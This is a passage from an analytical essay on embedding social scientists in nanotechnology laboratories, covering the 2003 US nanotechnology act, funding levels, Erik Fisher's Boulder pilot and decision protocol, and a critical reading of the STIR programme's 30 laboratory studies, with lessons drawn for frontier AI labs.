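# Embedding social scientists in nanotechnology laboratories: the evidence and its lessons for frontier AI labs

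## Why social scientists were placed in nanotechnology laboratories

In the early 2000s, nanotechnology centres in the United States and Europe began to take in social scientists and ethicists to study the social and ethical side of the research while it was under way. Policymakers who supported the idea hoped that these researchers would also influence the work. In this practice, known as embedding, a technical group (the host) takes in someone whose job is to examine social, ethical or safety questions during the work. The larger aim is socio-technical integration, which means bringing such questions into technical decisions as people make them, rather than after the results are in. Most of the evidence on whether embedding achieves that aim comes from nanotechnology.

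### The technology and the fear of a backlash

Nanotechnology is the study and manipulation of matter at a scale of roughly 1 to 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre). Materials that small can behave differently from larger pieces of the same substance, and governments expected to build industries on these differences. *Contradictory intent?* (Fisher and Mahajan, 2006) reports that US federal funding for nanotechnology rose from $116 million in 1997 to $960 million in 2004, and that the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main US funder of basic research, forecast an economic impact of more than $1 trillion by 2015.

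Officials had seen two earlier technologies meet public resistance. Nuclear power had faced fierce opposition despite experts' assurances that it was safe, at great cost to the industry. Public distrust of genetically modified crops had, by the usual account, wiped out expected profits. Then in 2000 Bill Joy, chief scientist at Sun Microsystems, argued in *Wired* that self-replicating machines could escape human control and that scientists should give up some lines of research. Michael Crichton's bestselling novel *Prey* (2002) used a similar idea, and the ETC Group, a campaigning organisation, asked whether nanotechnology might be the next asbestos.

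The historian Cyrus Mody thinks the fear was not very well founded. In *The larger world of nano* (2008), he calls the expected repeat of the crop controversy a "folk theory", the sociologist Arie Rip's term for beliefs that practitioners hold without much data. One survey even linked exposure to *Prey* with more favourable views of nanotechnology. Mody also thinks policymakers misread the crop dispute, which in his view came more from distrust of corporations and regulators than from worry about toxic food. If he is right, experts who reassured people about particles were addressing a concern that few people had.

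### The genome programme as precedent

The Human Genome Project, the international effort to read human DNA, was a readily available model. In 1988 it added a programme on the ethical, legal and social implications (ELSI) of its work, which gave research grants to academic social scientists and humanities scholars. The programme was well funded by the standards of the field. Bennett and Sarewitz, in *Too Little, Too Late?* (2005), put its share at five percent of project spending, a figure fixed by law.

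Critics said the programme had little power. Bennett and Sarewitz describe grant holders who worked apart from the genome scientists and had no formal way to get their findings to anyone setting science policy. The programme funded work on the consequences of genome research but did not address which research to do. Some members of Congress had worried about this from the start, and the National Institutes of Health tried without success to add a policy analysis function. Neither the geneticists nor the bioethicists pressed for a change, because the separation protected both groups' autonomy.

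A second complaint was that the programme lacked independence. Its money came from the genome project's own budget, and Viseu (2015), in *Caring for nanotechnology?*, argues that this dependence kept it from questioning the project itself. But she also credits the programme with funding important critical scholarship, and doubts that nanotechnology produced as much. This complicates the case for embedding, because the genome scholars' distance from the laboratory left them freer to criticise, even though it reduced their influence. Social scientists working inside a laboratory may have more influence but less freedom to criticise.

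Langdon Winner, a scholar of technology and politics, told a House of Representatives committee in April 2003 not to create a nano-ethics programme cut off from research and policy in the same way. By Mody's account, however, some promoters of nanotechnology thought the genome programme had worked rather well because it headed off public suspicions, such as the idea that the project was a cover for eugenics.

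### What Congress wrote in 2003

The *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (Public Law 108-153), which President George W. Bush signed on 3 December 2003, authorised about $3.7 billion over four years and listed eleven activities for the national programme. The tenth was to ensure that ethical, legal, environmental and other societal concerns "are considered during the development of nanotechnology". These concerns included the possible use of nanotechnology in developing "artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity".

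Four provisions set out how the considering should happen:

- Paragraph (A) creates a research programme to identify societal concerns and spread the results.
- Paragraph (B) obliges the large nanotechnology research centres to include activities that address such concerns.
- Paragraph (C) is the one that matters most for embedding. It calls for "integrating research on societal, ethical, and environmental concerns" with nanotechnology research, "insofar as possible".
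- Paragraph (D) provides for regular public discussion, for example through citizens' panels.

Fisher and Mahajan assessed how much each of these provisions could affect laboratory work. Provision (A) could produce many reports that nobody in a laboratory had to read. A centre could satisfy (B) by housing an ethics project that had no contact with its engineers. Only (C) ties the social research to the technical research, so they thought it could be a radical break with how the US government had run science.

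But Congress did not define integration, as Guston (2010) notes in passing in *The Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies*. Fisher and Mahajan point out that the act leaves open who should consider societal concerns, by what method, to what end, and with what authority. A scientist who thought about society for an afternoon and a social scientist with a say over the next experiment could both count. The act also required integration only "insofar as possible," which left room for argument because somebody would have to decide what was possible.

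The same list of activities includes "accelerating the deployment and application" of nanotechnology in the private sector. Fisher and Mahajan see an unresolved contradiction, because careful reflection takes time and the programme was supposed to outpace competitors. Congress required an annual report that breaks out spending on the societal activities, and a review every three years of whether the programme had adequately considered societal concerns. Neither requirement specifies what laboratories should do differently.

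### What people hoped to get from it

The fullest early rationale came before the act, in a 2001 report for the NSF by Mihail Roco and William Bainbridge, two architects of the national programme. In a passage that Viseu quotes at length, they argued that social scientists and philosophers should help set the programme's direction. They wrote that these scholars could learn enough about a particular technology to evaluate it properly and, as "professionally trained representatives of the public interest", could carry messages between scientists, officials and the public. They added that the scholars' input might increase the technology's benefits while "reducing the possibility of debilitating public controversies".

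This short passage combines promises of better research, a wider public voice and less trouble, which need not go together. A social scientist who represents the public well may find that the public objects. Roco and Bainbridge also expected the social scientists to "respect the professional integrity" of the nanoscientists. Viseu, who had been an in-house social scientist, reads this as a request not to disturb anything. Bennett and Sarewitz found a similar inconsistency elsewhere in the 2001 volume. Its introduction presents societal research as a way to exploit the technology "sooner, better, and with greater confidence", while a later chapter refers to making "necessary course corrections".

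Lawmakers had mixed motives as well. In *Governing with ambivalence* (2019), Fisher argues that they turned to integration because they were uncertain how the public would react, where the research would go, and how the technology would develop, and each of these could affect the others. On this reading, the mandate was a deliberate experiment. Bennett and Sarewitz talked to the congressional staff who drafted the bill, and they support part of this. The staff knew about the weakness of the genome programme and wanted social research to inform decisions about the science itself, which one of them called "common sense".

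They also found that ordinary politics shaped the mandate. Senate staff pushed for a national centre on societal questions partly because they thought a university in the home state of the committee's senior Democrat could win it. A Democratic representative got the public-participation language in exchange for her support. The clause on artificial intelligence reflected the concerns of a single member. Philip Bond, a senior Commerce Department official, recommended dealing with ethical issues early "as a business proposition". The mandate's vagueness probably helped it pass, since people who wanted quite different things could all vote for it, but it left the hosts to work out which of those things they had agreed to.

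### The money

The House Science Committee voted down an amendment that would have reserved at least five percent of the programme's funds for research on societal and ethical implications.

Actual spending was much lower. The national programme reported spending $182.2 million on education and societal dimensions from 2006 to 2010. David Guston, who directed the centre for nanotechnology in society at Arizona State University, calculated that this was 2.3 percent of the total budget. Most of it paid for education. Viseu reports Guston's estimate that only 0.5 to 1 percent of the total budget went to work on societal dimensions, or roughly $40 million to $80 million over five years.

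Other figures for the combined category are roughly similar. A budget summary from NIST, the US standards institute, lists $35 million for education and societal dimensions in the 2011 proposal, or 2 percent of about $1.76 billion. Mody gives a target of about 4 percent for a similar mixture. Bennett and Sarewitz put societal research at less than 0.4 percent of federal nanotechnology spending in the years before the act. Even the upper end of Guston's estimate is a fifth of what they say the genome programme received. Small budgets limit how many people can be in how many laboratories, and for how long, although they do not prove that those people had little influence.

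### Who pays, and who can leave

Institutions met the mandate in different ways, and the differences matter because they decide whom the social scientist depends on.

In-house staff are paid employees of the host. The Cornell NanoScale Facility, a shared laboratory where outside researchers make very small devices, employed Viseu in this way from 2004 to 2007. An in-house employee can attend the weekly staff meeting and hear about problems early, but she also has to think about keeping her job.

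Visiting researchers come from outside the laboratory for a limited period. The best-known scheme is Socio-Technical Integration Research (STIR), led by Erik Fisher, which placed social scientists in laboratories, ideally for twelve weeks. It started by training ten doctoral students. Visitors do not depend on the host laboratory for their salary, but the host still controls their access, and most research projects last much longer than twelve weeks.

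Separate research centres have their own staff, budget and research plans, and work with laboratories as partners. The NSF first planned to fund one national centre with about $13 million, but split the award between Arizona State University, which received $6.2 million for 2005 to 2010, and the University of California, Santa Barbara, which received $5 million. A centre can support a whole team and choose its own questions, but laboratories can ignore it, a weakness that also undermined the genome programme's influence. The categories overlap in practice. The Arizona centre, for example, ran STIR, which sent visitors into other people's laboratories.

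AI companies have recreated much of this. The firms building the most advanced systems employ staff to work on ethics, societal impact and safety, and in 2026 some of them began letting outside evaluators work inside them. According to a 2024 workshop summary from the National Nanotechnology Initiative, scholars had also applied insights from the initiative's activities to artificial intelligence. The uncertainty is the same one Congress left open in 2003. A company can give someone a desk, access and a title without giving that person any say over what it builds or releases, and the person may depend on the company's goodwill to keep all three. Nanotechnology laboratories tried versions of this for years, and researchers documented what happened.

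### What would count as influence

Accounts of embedding often report that it "made a difference", which can refer to very different effects. A five-level scale makes these claims easier to compare.

| Level of change | What is different afterwards | Laboratory example |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | What researchers notice or know | A chemist realises that she has never asked where her nanoparticle waste ends up |
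| Deliberation | What they discuss before they decide | Guston describes a laboratory group that used its regular meetings to discuss the ethics of its animal research, mostly on primates |
| Procedure | How they routinely do the work | A laboratory starts to monitor its air and to handle nanomaterial waste separately |
| Research direction | What they choose to study | Guston reports that a team working on early diagnosis of disease changed its research focus after a workshop on possible futures |
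| Stopping, delaying or declining | Whether they do the work at all | A group postpones making a new particle until toxicity tests come back |

The chemist, the air monitoring and the postponed particle are illustrations, not reported effects of embedding. The scale ranks results by how much the host has to change or give up, not by how good they are. A better waste procedure may protect more people than a cancelled experiment would. Bennett and Sarewitz observe that most scientists found Joy's proposal to abandon certain research incomprehensible as well as unacceptable, so a host that reached the last level and stopped work on social grounds would be acting against the prevailing view in its profession.

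Awareness is the easiest change for embedded researchers to produce, and it is weak evidence that they influenced anything. It requires nothing of the host. Scientists usually report it in conversation with the researcher who has spent weeks encouraging it, and a polite scientist will tend to say that the visits were thought-provoking.

Mody cites a survey of 82 laboratories and manufacturers that produced nanomaterials, in which 35 said that the materials posed no special risks and 25 described some. Organisations that believed there were special risks were more likely to monitor the workplace and to adopt specific waste practices. This is evidence of a link between what people think and what they do, but it is a correlation. Something else could explain both, such as a conscientious safety officer who convinces colleagues of the risks and also introduces the waste practices.

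Scientists can also become more aware of risks without an embedded social scientist. In interviews from about 2005, mostly with physicists and chemists, Maria Powell of the University of Wisconsin–Madison found nobody particularly worried about the risks of nanotechnology. In a 2007 survey of 363 leading US nanoscientists, 30 percent thought nanoparticles could cause new health problems, compared with 20 percent of the public. The interviews and the survey used different samples, so the comparison is rough, but Mody attributes the shift to scientists having absorbed the public policy debate. A social scientist who worked in a laboratory from 2005 to 2007 might have recorded the same shift and attributed it to her own work. To show influence, she would need a decision with a known date and some idea of what the group would have done without her.

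## The first trial: a humanist in a Colorado engineering laboratory

Erik Fisher spent 33 months with the Thermal and Nanotechnology Laboratory at the University of Colorado in Boulder, trying to observe research decisions as engineers made them. For twelve weeks in 2006, he worked closely with three of its graduate researchers, talking through the choices they faced at the bench. STIR, the programme that later sent social scientists into laboratories in many countries, took its method from this work. *Legislating the Laboratory?* (Phelps and Fisher, 2011) calls Fisher's study the programme's pilot.

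Fisher had already worked with engineers. He had degrees in philosophy, mathematics and classics, and from 1999 to 2003, according to the author note in Fisher and Mahajan, he was humanities adviser to the university's engineering college, where he developed courses that brought social questions into technical training. He then began a doctorate in science and technology policy. His two advisers on the laboratory project were Carl Mitcham, a philosopher of technology, and Roop Mahajan, who directed the laboratory. Mahajan was therefore supervising a study of his own laboratory, which probably made access easier but is also a reason for caution about the results.

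### Why he studied ordinary decisions

According to a summary of the study, *nanotechnology and society*, Fisher focused on "the nature of engineering decisions" and on whether researchers could adjust them in response to social concerns. He did not draw up the list of ethical issues that might be expected of a humanist in a laboratory.

*Midstream Modulation of Technology* (Fisher, Mahajan and Mitcham, 2006) sets out the reasoning, dividing the governance of a technology into three stages. Upstream, policymakers and funders decide what research to authorise. Midstream, scientists and engineers decide how to carry it out. Downstream, users decide whether to adopt the results, within whatever limits regulators set. Governments have tools for the first and last stages, but upstream nobody knows enough about the technology to steer it well, and downstream it may be too late to change much. Midstream,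 engineers are finding out what the technology can do and still have some freedom to change how they develop it.

The word "modulation" comes from Arie Rip, who argued that technical change has so much momentum of its own that anyone trying to govern it can do little more than adjust what is already happening. Midstream modulation means altering research work in light of broader social goals, within the work's existing constraints. For example, an engineer modulates her research when she replaces a toxic solvent with a milder one to protect whoever handles the waste.

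Fisher and colleagues also argued on practical grounds that engineers would be reluctant to discuss social criticism of their work if it didn't immediately help them make decisions differently. Engineers routinely leave out broader considerations to keep a problem manageable, and much of their training teaches them to do so. Even with a good list of issues, they would still have to work out which ones were relevant to their next experiment.

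The drawback of this approach is that it mostly takes the project as given. The 2006 paper acknowledges that laboratory work contains smaller decisions about what to do and whether to do it, but a student who is discussing how to grow a nanotube is unlikely to ask whether anyone should grow one. The same paper recommends the approach partly because it "can be phrased in terms of aiding existing goals". That makes the approach easier for a host to accept, but it also makes it unlikely that a group will reach the top of the scale of change, where it stops or declines work.

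### What the graduate students controlled

Fisher's approach depends on laboratory researchers having decisions to make. In an April 2006 poster, *Integrating Societal Concerns into Nanotechnology Research*, Fisher reported from observation and interviews that graduate researchers had significant influence over technical decisions. The work involved many unknowns, so they proceeded by trial and error and had to choose what to try next. They were responsible for carrying out the research, which gave them freedom in how to do it. They also took part in group meetings, where they could argue for their choices.

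The same researchers thought that social concerns were the group leader's responsibility. Fisher interpreted this as a belief that "others" consider these concerns before the research starts. If the leader expects funders and regulators to handle them, nobody considers them while the work is under way. The interviews do not show that this happened in Boulder, but the researchers' answers are consistent with it.

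The students could easily name possible benefits of their work but found it hard to name possible harms. Fisher suggested that it might have been too early in the research to identify any harms. That is plausible, but the students could identify benefits at the same stage. They may have had more practice at this, because researchers have to describe the expected benefits of their work in grant proposals.

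Some of the researchers also resisted the conversation. Fisher's lecture slides, *Laboratory Engagements* (2008), quote objections such as "it's not our job" and "Others will decide".

### The decision protocol

To get past these objections Fisher used a decision protocol, a fixed set of questions that he and a researcher worked through together. The version on the 2006 poster has five steps: identify a decision, identify the alternatives, identify the considerations driving it, write down the decision and the reasons for it, and repeat as necessary. By the time of the 2008 slides it had settled into four parts, which STIR researchers still use. Yaddanapudi, Fisher and Hahn (2026), in *Enhancing translation capacities of COVID-19 researchers through interdisciplinary collaboration*, lay them out as a two-by-two grid:

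1. The opportunity is a decision that the researcher will have to make soon, often because a problem has come up. How the researcher frames the problem matters, since the framing can rule out some answers before anyone has discussed them.
2. The considerations are whatever bears on the choice, such as cost, equipment, a supervisor's preferences, safety, or what the eventual users might want.
3. The alternatives are the options that the researcher can see. There may be only one at first.
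4. The outcomes are the option the researcher will probably choose and what may follow from it.

The conversation can return to any part of the grid, and the same decision can come up again in a later week. Fisher built in this repetition because he had found that several people could make a research decision together in stages, and a single interview would cover only one stage.

Fisher and Guston (2011), in *STIR*, an annual report on the later programme, explain how the exercise can change a decision. As a researcher describes routine choices week after week, they tend to take more considerations into account, which may include ethical or environmental ones, and they can also come to see more alternatives. Occasionally the considerations and alternatives interact, and the decision changes. To replace a hazardous chemical, for example, a researcher needs both a concern about it and knowledge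 of a substitute. The protocol is useful when it brings the two into the same conversation.

The embedded researcher is not supposed to recommend anything. In Boulder, according to *nanotechnology and society*, Fisher did not try to alter decisions, only to make researchers aware that they could alter them. Yaddanapudi and colleagues go further and credit the protocol itself with keeping the questioner's values and suggestions out of the discussion, which seems too strong. If someone asks every week whether there is another way to do a thing, most people will begin to suspect that there should be one. The protocol probably does prevent lecturing, which is useful, but the questioner still influences researchers by choosing what to ask about.

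### Three stages of modulation

Fisher divides what happens in these conversations into three stages. In the first, de facto modulation, social and other factors shape a decision without the researcher noticing. For example, a student uses a certain chemical because the group has always used it, a habit shaped by the budget, the supplier and an old safety rule. This happens in every laboratory, whether or not a humanist is visiting.

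Reflexive modulation begins when researchers notice these influences and recognise their own part in them. The evidence is usually something they say, such as an admission that a step they had described as automatic was a choice.

In deliberate modulation, the researcher uses that awareness to do something differently. The evidence should be a change in practice that others could observe. The 2006 paper called this stage "goal-directed". Fisher and Guston later separated "deliberative" modulation, in which people decide by a better process, from "deliberate" modulation, in which they pursue a goal. On the five-level scale, reflexive modulation is a change in awareness and deliberative modulation is a change in deliberation. Deliberate modulation could be anything from a new procedure to a cancelled project, so readers can tell little from the label alone about how much a host gave up.

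A recent case shows how STIR researchers trace the sequence, and how loosely they can apply its last stage. Yaddanapudi and colleagues followed four early-career scientists on a German COVID-19 project for twelve weeks. In the first week, one of them described public engagement as taking time away from the laboratory, which the paper classes as de facto modulation. In the second week, the same scientist said that talking with the public could help people trust the results, which the paper classes as reflexive modulation. In the twelfth week, after some pleasant feedback from the public, the scientist promised to "absolutely join" the institute's open science day. The paper classes this as deliberate modulation, although it defines that stage as an observable shift in practice and the scientist had only stated an intention.

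In 2006, Fisher and colleagues wrote that greater awareness "may not lead to clear instances of things done differently", and that its immediate purpose was to make such changes possible. They also expected relatively few chances to change a technology's course, but thought chances to raise awareness might be plentiful. By their account, studies would therefore commonly find only greater awareness.

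### From ferrocene to ferrofluid

The best-documented decision from Boulder is about carbon nanotubes, hollow cylinders of carbon far thinner than a hair. Engineers typically grow them by heating a carbon-containing gas with a catalyst, often tiny particles of iron. Fisher groups one researcher's remarks under the protocol's four parts.

The opportunity was the question "Can we grow tubes in a fiber?" The considerations were mostly technical and included the fibre's properties, its very small size and the experimental procedure. The researcher did not know whether the result would be useful, and gave "Why not try it and see" as the reason for going ahead. None of the listed considerations concerned safety or the environment.

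Under "alternatives", the researcher at first had one catalyst in mind. "I can only think of Ferrocene", reads the first remark, referring to an iron compound that laboratories commonly use for this purpose. While the protocol's question about other options was still open, a second remark reads "Maybe ferrofluid", which is a liquid with magnetic particles, usually of iron oxide, suspended in it. This suggestion appears in the slides as the researcher's own.

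The attempt with ferrocene was a "failed experiment". The ferrofluid that replaced it worked, and the researcher reported, "Now it's actually turning out to be something." The researcher also liked no longer needing ferrocene, which was "messy". In Fisher's terms, using ferrocene because nothing else came to mind was de facto modulation, realizing there was a choice was reflexive modulation, and switching catalysts was deliberate modulation.

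Fisher lists other changes the same researcher made during the study: a different method of disposal, a modified experimental set-up and a set of safety rules. He classes all of these, along with the new catalyst, as related to environment, health and safety.

The new catalyst, ferrofluid, still appears in a doctoral dissertation dated 29 August 2007, which describes using it to grow carbon nanostructures on quartz, including inside tubes and fibres as small as 50 micrometres across. The experiment had begun without a known application, but the dissertation explores using the nanostructures in thermal detectors and heat-conducting coatings.

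On the scale of change, this was clearly a change in procedure. It came close to a change in research direction, because the ferrofluid became part of a dissertation, but the group was still trying to grow nanotubes in small spaces. Fisher says the discussions "salvaged a research project", which helps explain why a laboratory might welcome them. He also quotes a comment by Pierre-Benoît Joly and Arie Rip in *Nature* in 2007 that midstream modulation "can produce research and development options not previously considered". They added that this is especially valuable if research directors are truly committed to socially beneficial innovation. The Boulder decision is not a test of that commitment, because the cleaner option was also the one that worked.

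### Would it have happened anyway?

The summary in *nanotechnology and society* states that one researcher altered several decisions "as a result of the study". The best support for that claim comes from Fisher's slides. Before the collaboration, he had seen no sign that the group discussed the broader dimensions of its work, including its risks, when it set priorities, wrote proposals, designed experiments, interpreted results or assessed doctoral students. He met resistance when he introduced such discussion. Two of the three researchers then went from resisting it to supporting it, all three showed more awareness on his measure, and one changed their laboratory practice. If the group had not been having these discussions and did not at first want them, the discussions probably would not have started without him.

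This is a reasonable argument about the conversations but a weaker one about the catalyst. We can't tell whether the researcher would have tried ferrofluid anyway without knowing how often people in the group changed materials when nobody was interviewing them. Fisher himself had found that they worked by trial and error, and an engineer whose experiment has just failed has a strong reason to try another catalyst, whether or not a humanist is present. The protocol may have brought the idea forward by a month or only by a day.

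The disposal method and the safety rules are less impressive as science, but they are better evidence that the humanist influenced the lab. Neither helps nanotubes grow, so a failed experiment does not explain why the lab adopted them. A visit from a safety officer or a remark by a colleague might have prompted them, but twelve weeks of talk about considerations and alternatives is at least a likely cause.

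The trial covered one laboratory and had no comparison group, so it could not establish whether the protocol caused the third researcher's changes. The other two went through the same twelve weeks without changing their practices. This shows that the protocol does not reliably produce such changes, but not what the third would have done without it. Fisher stated his hypotheses in advance on the 2006 poster, which guards against inventing them to fit the results, but several were hard to disprove. For example, a single case could confirm that subtle modulation of research decisions "is possible".

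Fisher also invented the protocol, asked the questions, judged whether awareness had risen and reported the findings. His adviser ran the laboratory and co-wrote the 2006 account of the study. None of this suggests that anyone was dishonest, but the students were talking to a colleague about a project their own director supported, and they had little reason to call it a waste of time. Later STIR studies added checks. Yaddanapudi and colleagues describe asking participants to vet the interpretation at the end of each session, and having mentors and peers within the STIR community examine the researcher's methods. These checks should catch misquotation and some wishful interpretation, but they don't provide a comparison group, and the peers use the same method themselves.

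The problem is easy to miss because "modulation" is used in two senses. In Fisher's framework, modulation happens all the time, and the visitor only helps people see it. But *Epistemic Trust as a Mechanism for Ethics Integration* (2026), a paper on ethics workshops, describes the modulations that STIR studies have documented as changes "attributable to engagement with embedded researchers". Under that definition, recording a change as a modulation assumes that engagement with the researcher caused it.

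Fisher's later claims for the study were modest. Fisher and Guston (2012), in *STIR*, say it gave "preliminary evidence" that laboratory work could become more sensitive to its social implications without harm to the research. They set up the larger programme to find out whether the result would hold in other laboratories and with less time and labour. The visitors in that programme had about twelve weeks in each laboratory, whereas Fisher had 33 months in Boulder and had already spent four years advising the engineering college.

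## Thirty laboratories compared

In April 2009 the NSF gave Fisher $540,000 over three years for the larger programme. CSPO's *Socio-Technical Integration Research (STIR)*, a web page from the Arizona State University consortium that housed the project, describes the original plan for 20 studies, with the ten doctoral students each working in one laboratory at home and one abroad. Other researchers later joined as associates, and the project eventually coordinated 30 studies in 13 countries.

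The results come from Fisher's final report to the NSF, which the grants database Grantome reproduces. The hosts worked on nanotechnology, synthetic biology, neuroscience and other new fields. Each visit was meant to last twelve weeks if possible. The hosts were free to ignore anything that emerged.

Fisher reports that the laboratory researchers came to see their work differently in 93 percent of the 30 studies (28), deliberated more about values in 83 percent (25), and made practical adjustments to procedures or research directions in 66 percent (20).

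These figures are high for visitors with no authority, but they depend on the unit being counted. A study seems to count as producing an adjustment if anyone in the laboratory adjusted anything. By that standard the Boulder trial would also count, although two of its three researchers went on working as before.

### The figures by protocol use

Fisher let the social scientists experiment with his decision protocol, and some preferred other methods. Eleven studies used the protocol frequently to structure the conversations, eleven used it infrequently, and eight did not use it for this purpose. He gives only percentages for what these groups recorded, but readers can calculate the counts from them.

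- **Deliberation:** Fisher reports it in 95 percent of the 22 studies that used the protocol, which is 20.9, or 21 studies. He reports it in half of the other eight, which is 4. The sum is 25 of 30, and that matches his overall figure of 83 percent.
- **Adjustments:** Fisher reports them in 90 percent of the 22, which is 19.8, or 20 studies, and in none of the other eight. Twenty of 30 is 66.7 percent, which he gives as 66.
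- **Frequent and infrequent use:** All 11 of the frequent users recorded adjustments, which leaves 9 for the 11 infrequent users.

| Use of the protocol | Studies | More deliberation (derived count) | Adjustments (derived count) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 11 | no separate figure | 11 |
| Infrequent | 11 | no separate figure | 9 |
| Frequent and infrequent together | 22 | 21 | 20 |
| None | 8 | 4 | 0 |
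| All studies | 30 | 25 | 20 |

The difference between frequent and infrequent use rests on two studies, and both would fall in the same group almost half the time even if frequency made no difference. The difference between some use and none is much less likely to be due to chance. If using the protocol were unrelated to recording an adjustment, there would be about a 1 in 130,000 chance of all 20 studies with an adjustment being among the 22 users.

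That calculation treats the studies as independent, but each of the ten core students did two studies, and a student who disliked the protocol in one laboratory probably disliked it in the next. If four or five people did the eight studies that did not use it, the comparison partly reflects differences between those people and their colleagues.

The protocol seems to have mattered much less for awareness. All but two of the 30 studies found new ways of seeing the work, so at least six of the eight that didn't use the protocol must have done so.

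### What the comparison can prove

The gap is too large to be due to chance, but the protocol is only one possible cause. The social scientists chose whether to use it, and those who did had presumably come to see whether decisions could change. Those who mainly wanted to observe a laboratory had less reason to use it. The two groups would also have differed in other ways, such as how often they asked questions and how much they hoped for a result.

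The hosts also influenced how much the visiting social scientists used the protocol. It takes up a researcher's time every week, and researchers who are suspicious of their visitor will not give that time for long. Frequent use may therefore be a sign that the researchers were already open to suggestions, and that openness could explain both the protocol sessions and the adjustments.

The protocol prompts a conversation, but it also makes changes easier to detect, because it leaves a dated record of what a researcher planned, what she was considering and what else she might have done. Using these records, a visitor can see that a plan changed between the fourth week and the seventh. Otherwise the visitor has to rely on memory and ordinary field notes. The figure of zero in eight looks odd, because laboratories change how they do things all the time and four of those eight studies recorded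 new deliberation about values. It's possible that nothing practical followed from that deliberation, or that nobody kept notes that would have shown it.

Fisher could have separated these explanations by assigning the protocol randomly and having someone other than the visitor look for changes in notebooks and purchase orders, though this would have been a lot of extra work for ten doctoral students who also had dissertations to write. He is careful in places, writing that the adjustments "correlated to the interactions", but he goes beyond a correlation when he recommends that policymakers support regular, structured conversations about concrete research.

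The recommendation seems a reasonable bet to me, because a visitor who keeps asking about the next decision probably has a better chance of affecting it than one who is merely present. But every laboratory in the comparison had a visitor, so we can't tell how many of the 20 would have made the same adjustments without one.

### What the laboratories adjusted

A laboratory that changed its gloves would count the same in the total as one that changed its research programme. The examples in Fisher's final report and in the annual reports by Fisher and Guston give a better idea of how large the changes were.

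| Level of change | Mainly social or safety reasons | Mainly better or faster research |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberation | A director accepts that two contradictory visions may be guiding his group's work | No example |
| Procedure | Researchers go back to wearing lab coats; an engineer stops putting nanomaterials in the municipal waste; a genetics laboratory starts a newsletter for patients | A treatment process becomes nearly 15 hours shorter; a group finds a new approach to a failed experiment |
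| Research direction | No example | A study of dishwasher detergent moves from the wet cycle to the dry cycle |
| Stopping, delaying or declining | No example | No example |

The waste case is the most persuasive of the social ones. Bastien Miorin, a master's student in political science, asked an environmental engineering laboratory in the United States how it disposed of nanomaterials. One researcher called the discussion "a waste of time" and dismissed the idea that the public might be concerned. Soon afterwards he stopped putting the material in the municipal waste and called a meeting on whether to treat it as hazardous. The group could not decide. There are good reasons to think the conversation caused the change, since the researcher had been hostile at first and the change made extra work for him without improving his results.

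The detergent case ranks higher on the scale but is weaker evidence of social influence. A researcher in Paul Ellwood's study was testing whether nanoparticles in dishwasher detergent stick to plates. Experiments on the wet cycle found nothing, so he turned to the dry cycle, an idea that had come up in an earlier protocol session, and got much more revealing results. As with the catalyst in Boulder, the disappointing experiments were reason enough to try something else, though whether particles stay on plates may well matter to the people who eat from them.

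Federica Lucivero, a philosopher, told a US group that it was justifying its long-term agenda in two incompatible ways. The director thanked her and suggested that it might soon be time to reconsider the agenda. This was promising deliberation that might have led to the largest change of all, but it was still some way short of a new agenda.

Fisher takes the efficiency gains as a sign that scientific creativity and responsiveness to society can reinforce each other, but the examples support a narrower claim. A process that runs 15 hours faster benefits the laboratory without making its research more responsive to anyone outside. If the 66 percent includes gains like this one, as it seems to, the share of laboratories that adjusted something for social reasons is lower, though Fisher does not say by how much.

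### Lab coats and a mouse gene

Daan Schuurbiers, a Dutch philosopher and one of the ten core students, published the most detailed account of a pair of STIR studies. *What happens in the Lab* (2011) describes his twelve weeks at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands and twelve at Arizona State University in Tempe. He worked closely with four doctoral students in molecular biology and spent 8 to 12 hours a week in the laboratory. He also recruited four other students as "controls" and interviewed them only at the beginning and the end.

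This was a real improvement on the Boulder design, but Schuurbiers made little use of it. He quotes the controls' opening interviews but never compares how the two groups' answers changed. Readers therefore can't tell from his article whether the controls also became more reflective over three months of doctoral work.

He divides what the students learned into first-order learning, which means solving problems within one's existing goals and values, and second-order learning, which means examining those goals and values.

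Schuurbiers is candid about what caused his first-order examples. One Delft student found a calculation error during the study. He said that explaining his work to Schuurbiers had made him think, but so had preparing a presentation for a work meeting, and that "it comes from both sides". On other occasions, Schuurbiers suggested ways to save time and found that the students had often already thought of them.

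The return to wearing lab coats is the best-documented change in practice. Schuurbiers had noticed researchers putting on gloves to handle acrylamide, a harmful chemical, and then opening cupboards without taking a glove off. He raised this at his last group meeting, and an argument about safety rules followed. A few days later he heard, without asking, that several people were wearing their lab coats again. One of them said he had been meaning to for some time, and that after the presentation he saw a colleague in a coat and realised he would not be the only one.

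In this case, the change came soon after a dated event, and a witness volunteered the connection between the two. The event was a presentation in which Schuurbiers pointed out that the group was breaking its own safety rules. STIR's clearest single success therefore followed something close to a reprimand, although its method depends on asking questions without prescribing answers.

In the best-known second-order example, a Delft student needed to insert a gene into a microorganism and could use either a human or a mouse version. He discussed only technical matters with his supervisors. In a protocol session, he told Schuurbiers that he had picked the mouse gene partly because it felt "safer", and that using human DNA would mean putting "a piece of human" in a microorganism. The two then discussed public concern and whether a gene's origin should matter.

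The student chose the mouse gene before this conversation, so the conversation cannot have changed his choice and is weak evidence of influence. It did bring out a moral reservation that had influenced the decision without anyone discussing it, which suggests that scientists take more into account than they admit to their supervisors.

Schuurbiers also pressed the students on funding. They argued that nobody can predict which research will turn out to be useful, so demands for social relevance would hold science back. Yet private funders who expected practical applications were paying for most of their projects. Under questioning, the students saw that somebody has to choose what to fund and needs some basis for choosing. Schuurbiers writes that the value of these talks lay in the reflection and "not so much in having motivated directly observable changes in practice".

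At a STIR workshop in the summer of 2010, Schuurbiers presented the gene example and a second one. Fisher told him that the written version had convinced him, but that he was no longer convinced either example involved second-order learning. "Did this stick with someone?" he asked about the gene. "If there are consequences, I care." Schuurbiers objected that he had defined second-order learning as reflection on the research system, and that Fisher now wanted it to have effects as well.

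I think Fisher was right to ask. If the project's director thought a good conversation was not enough, readers of his final report should give the 93 and 83 percent figures less weight than the 66 percent figure.

### An antibiotic in Basel

*From Anthropologist to Actant (and Back to Anthropology)* (2015) is the source for the account of that workshop. Its author, the anthropologist Anthony Stavrianakis, was another of the ten students. He brought out the protocol more than a hundred times at a laboratory in Basel, Switzerland, that engineers bacteria and cell components to make valuable chemicals, and he concluded that the method had not worked for him.

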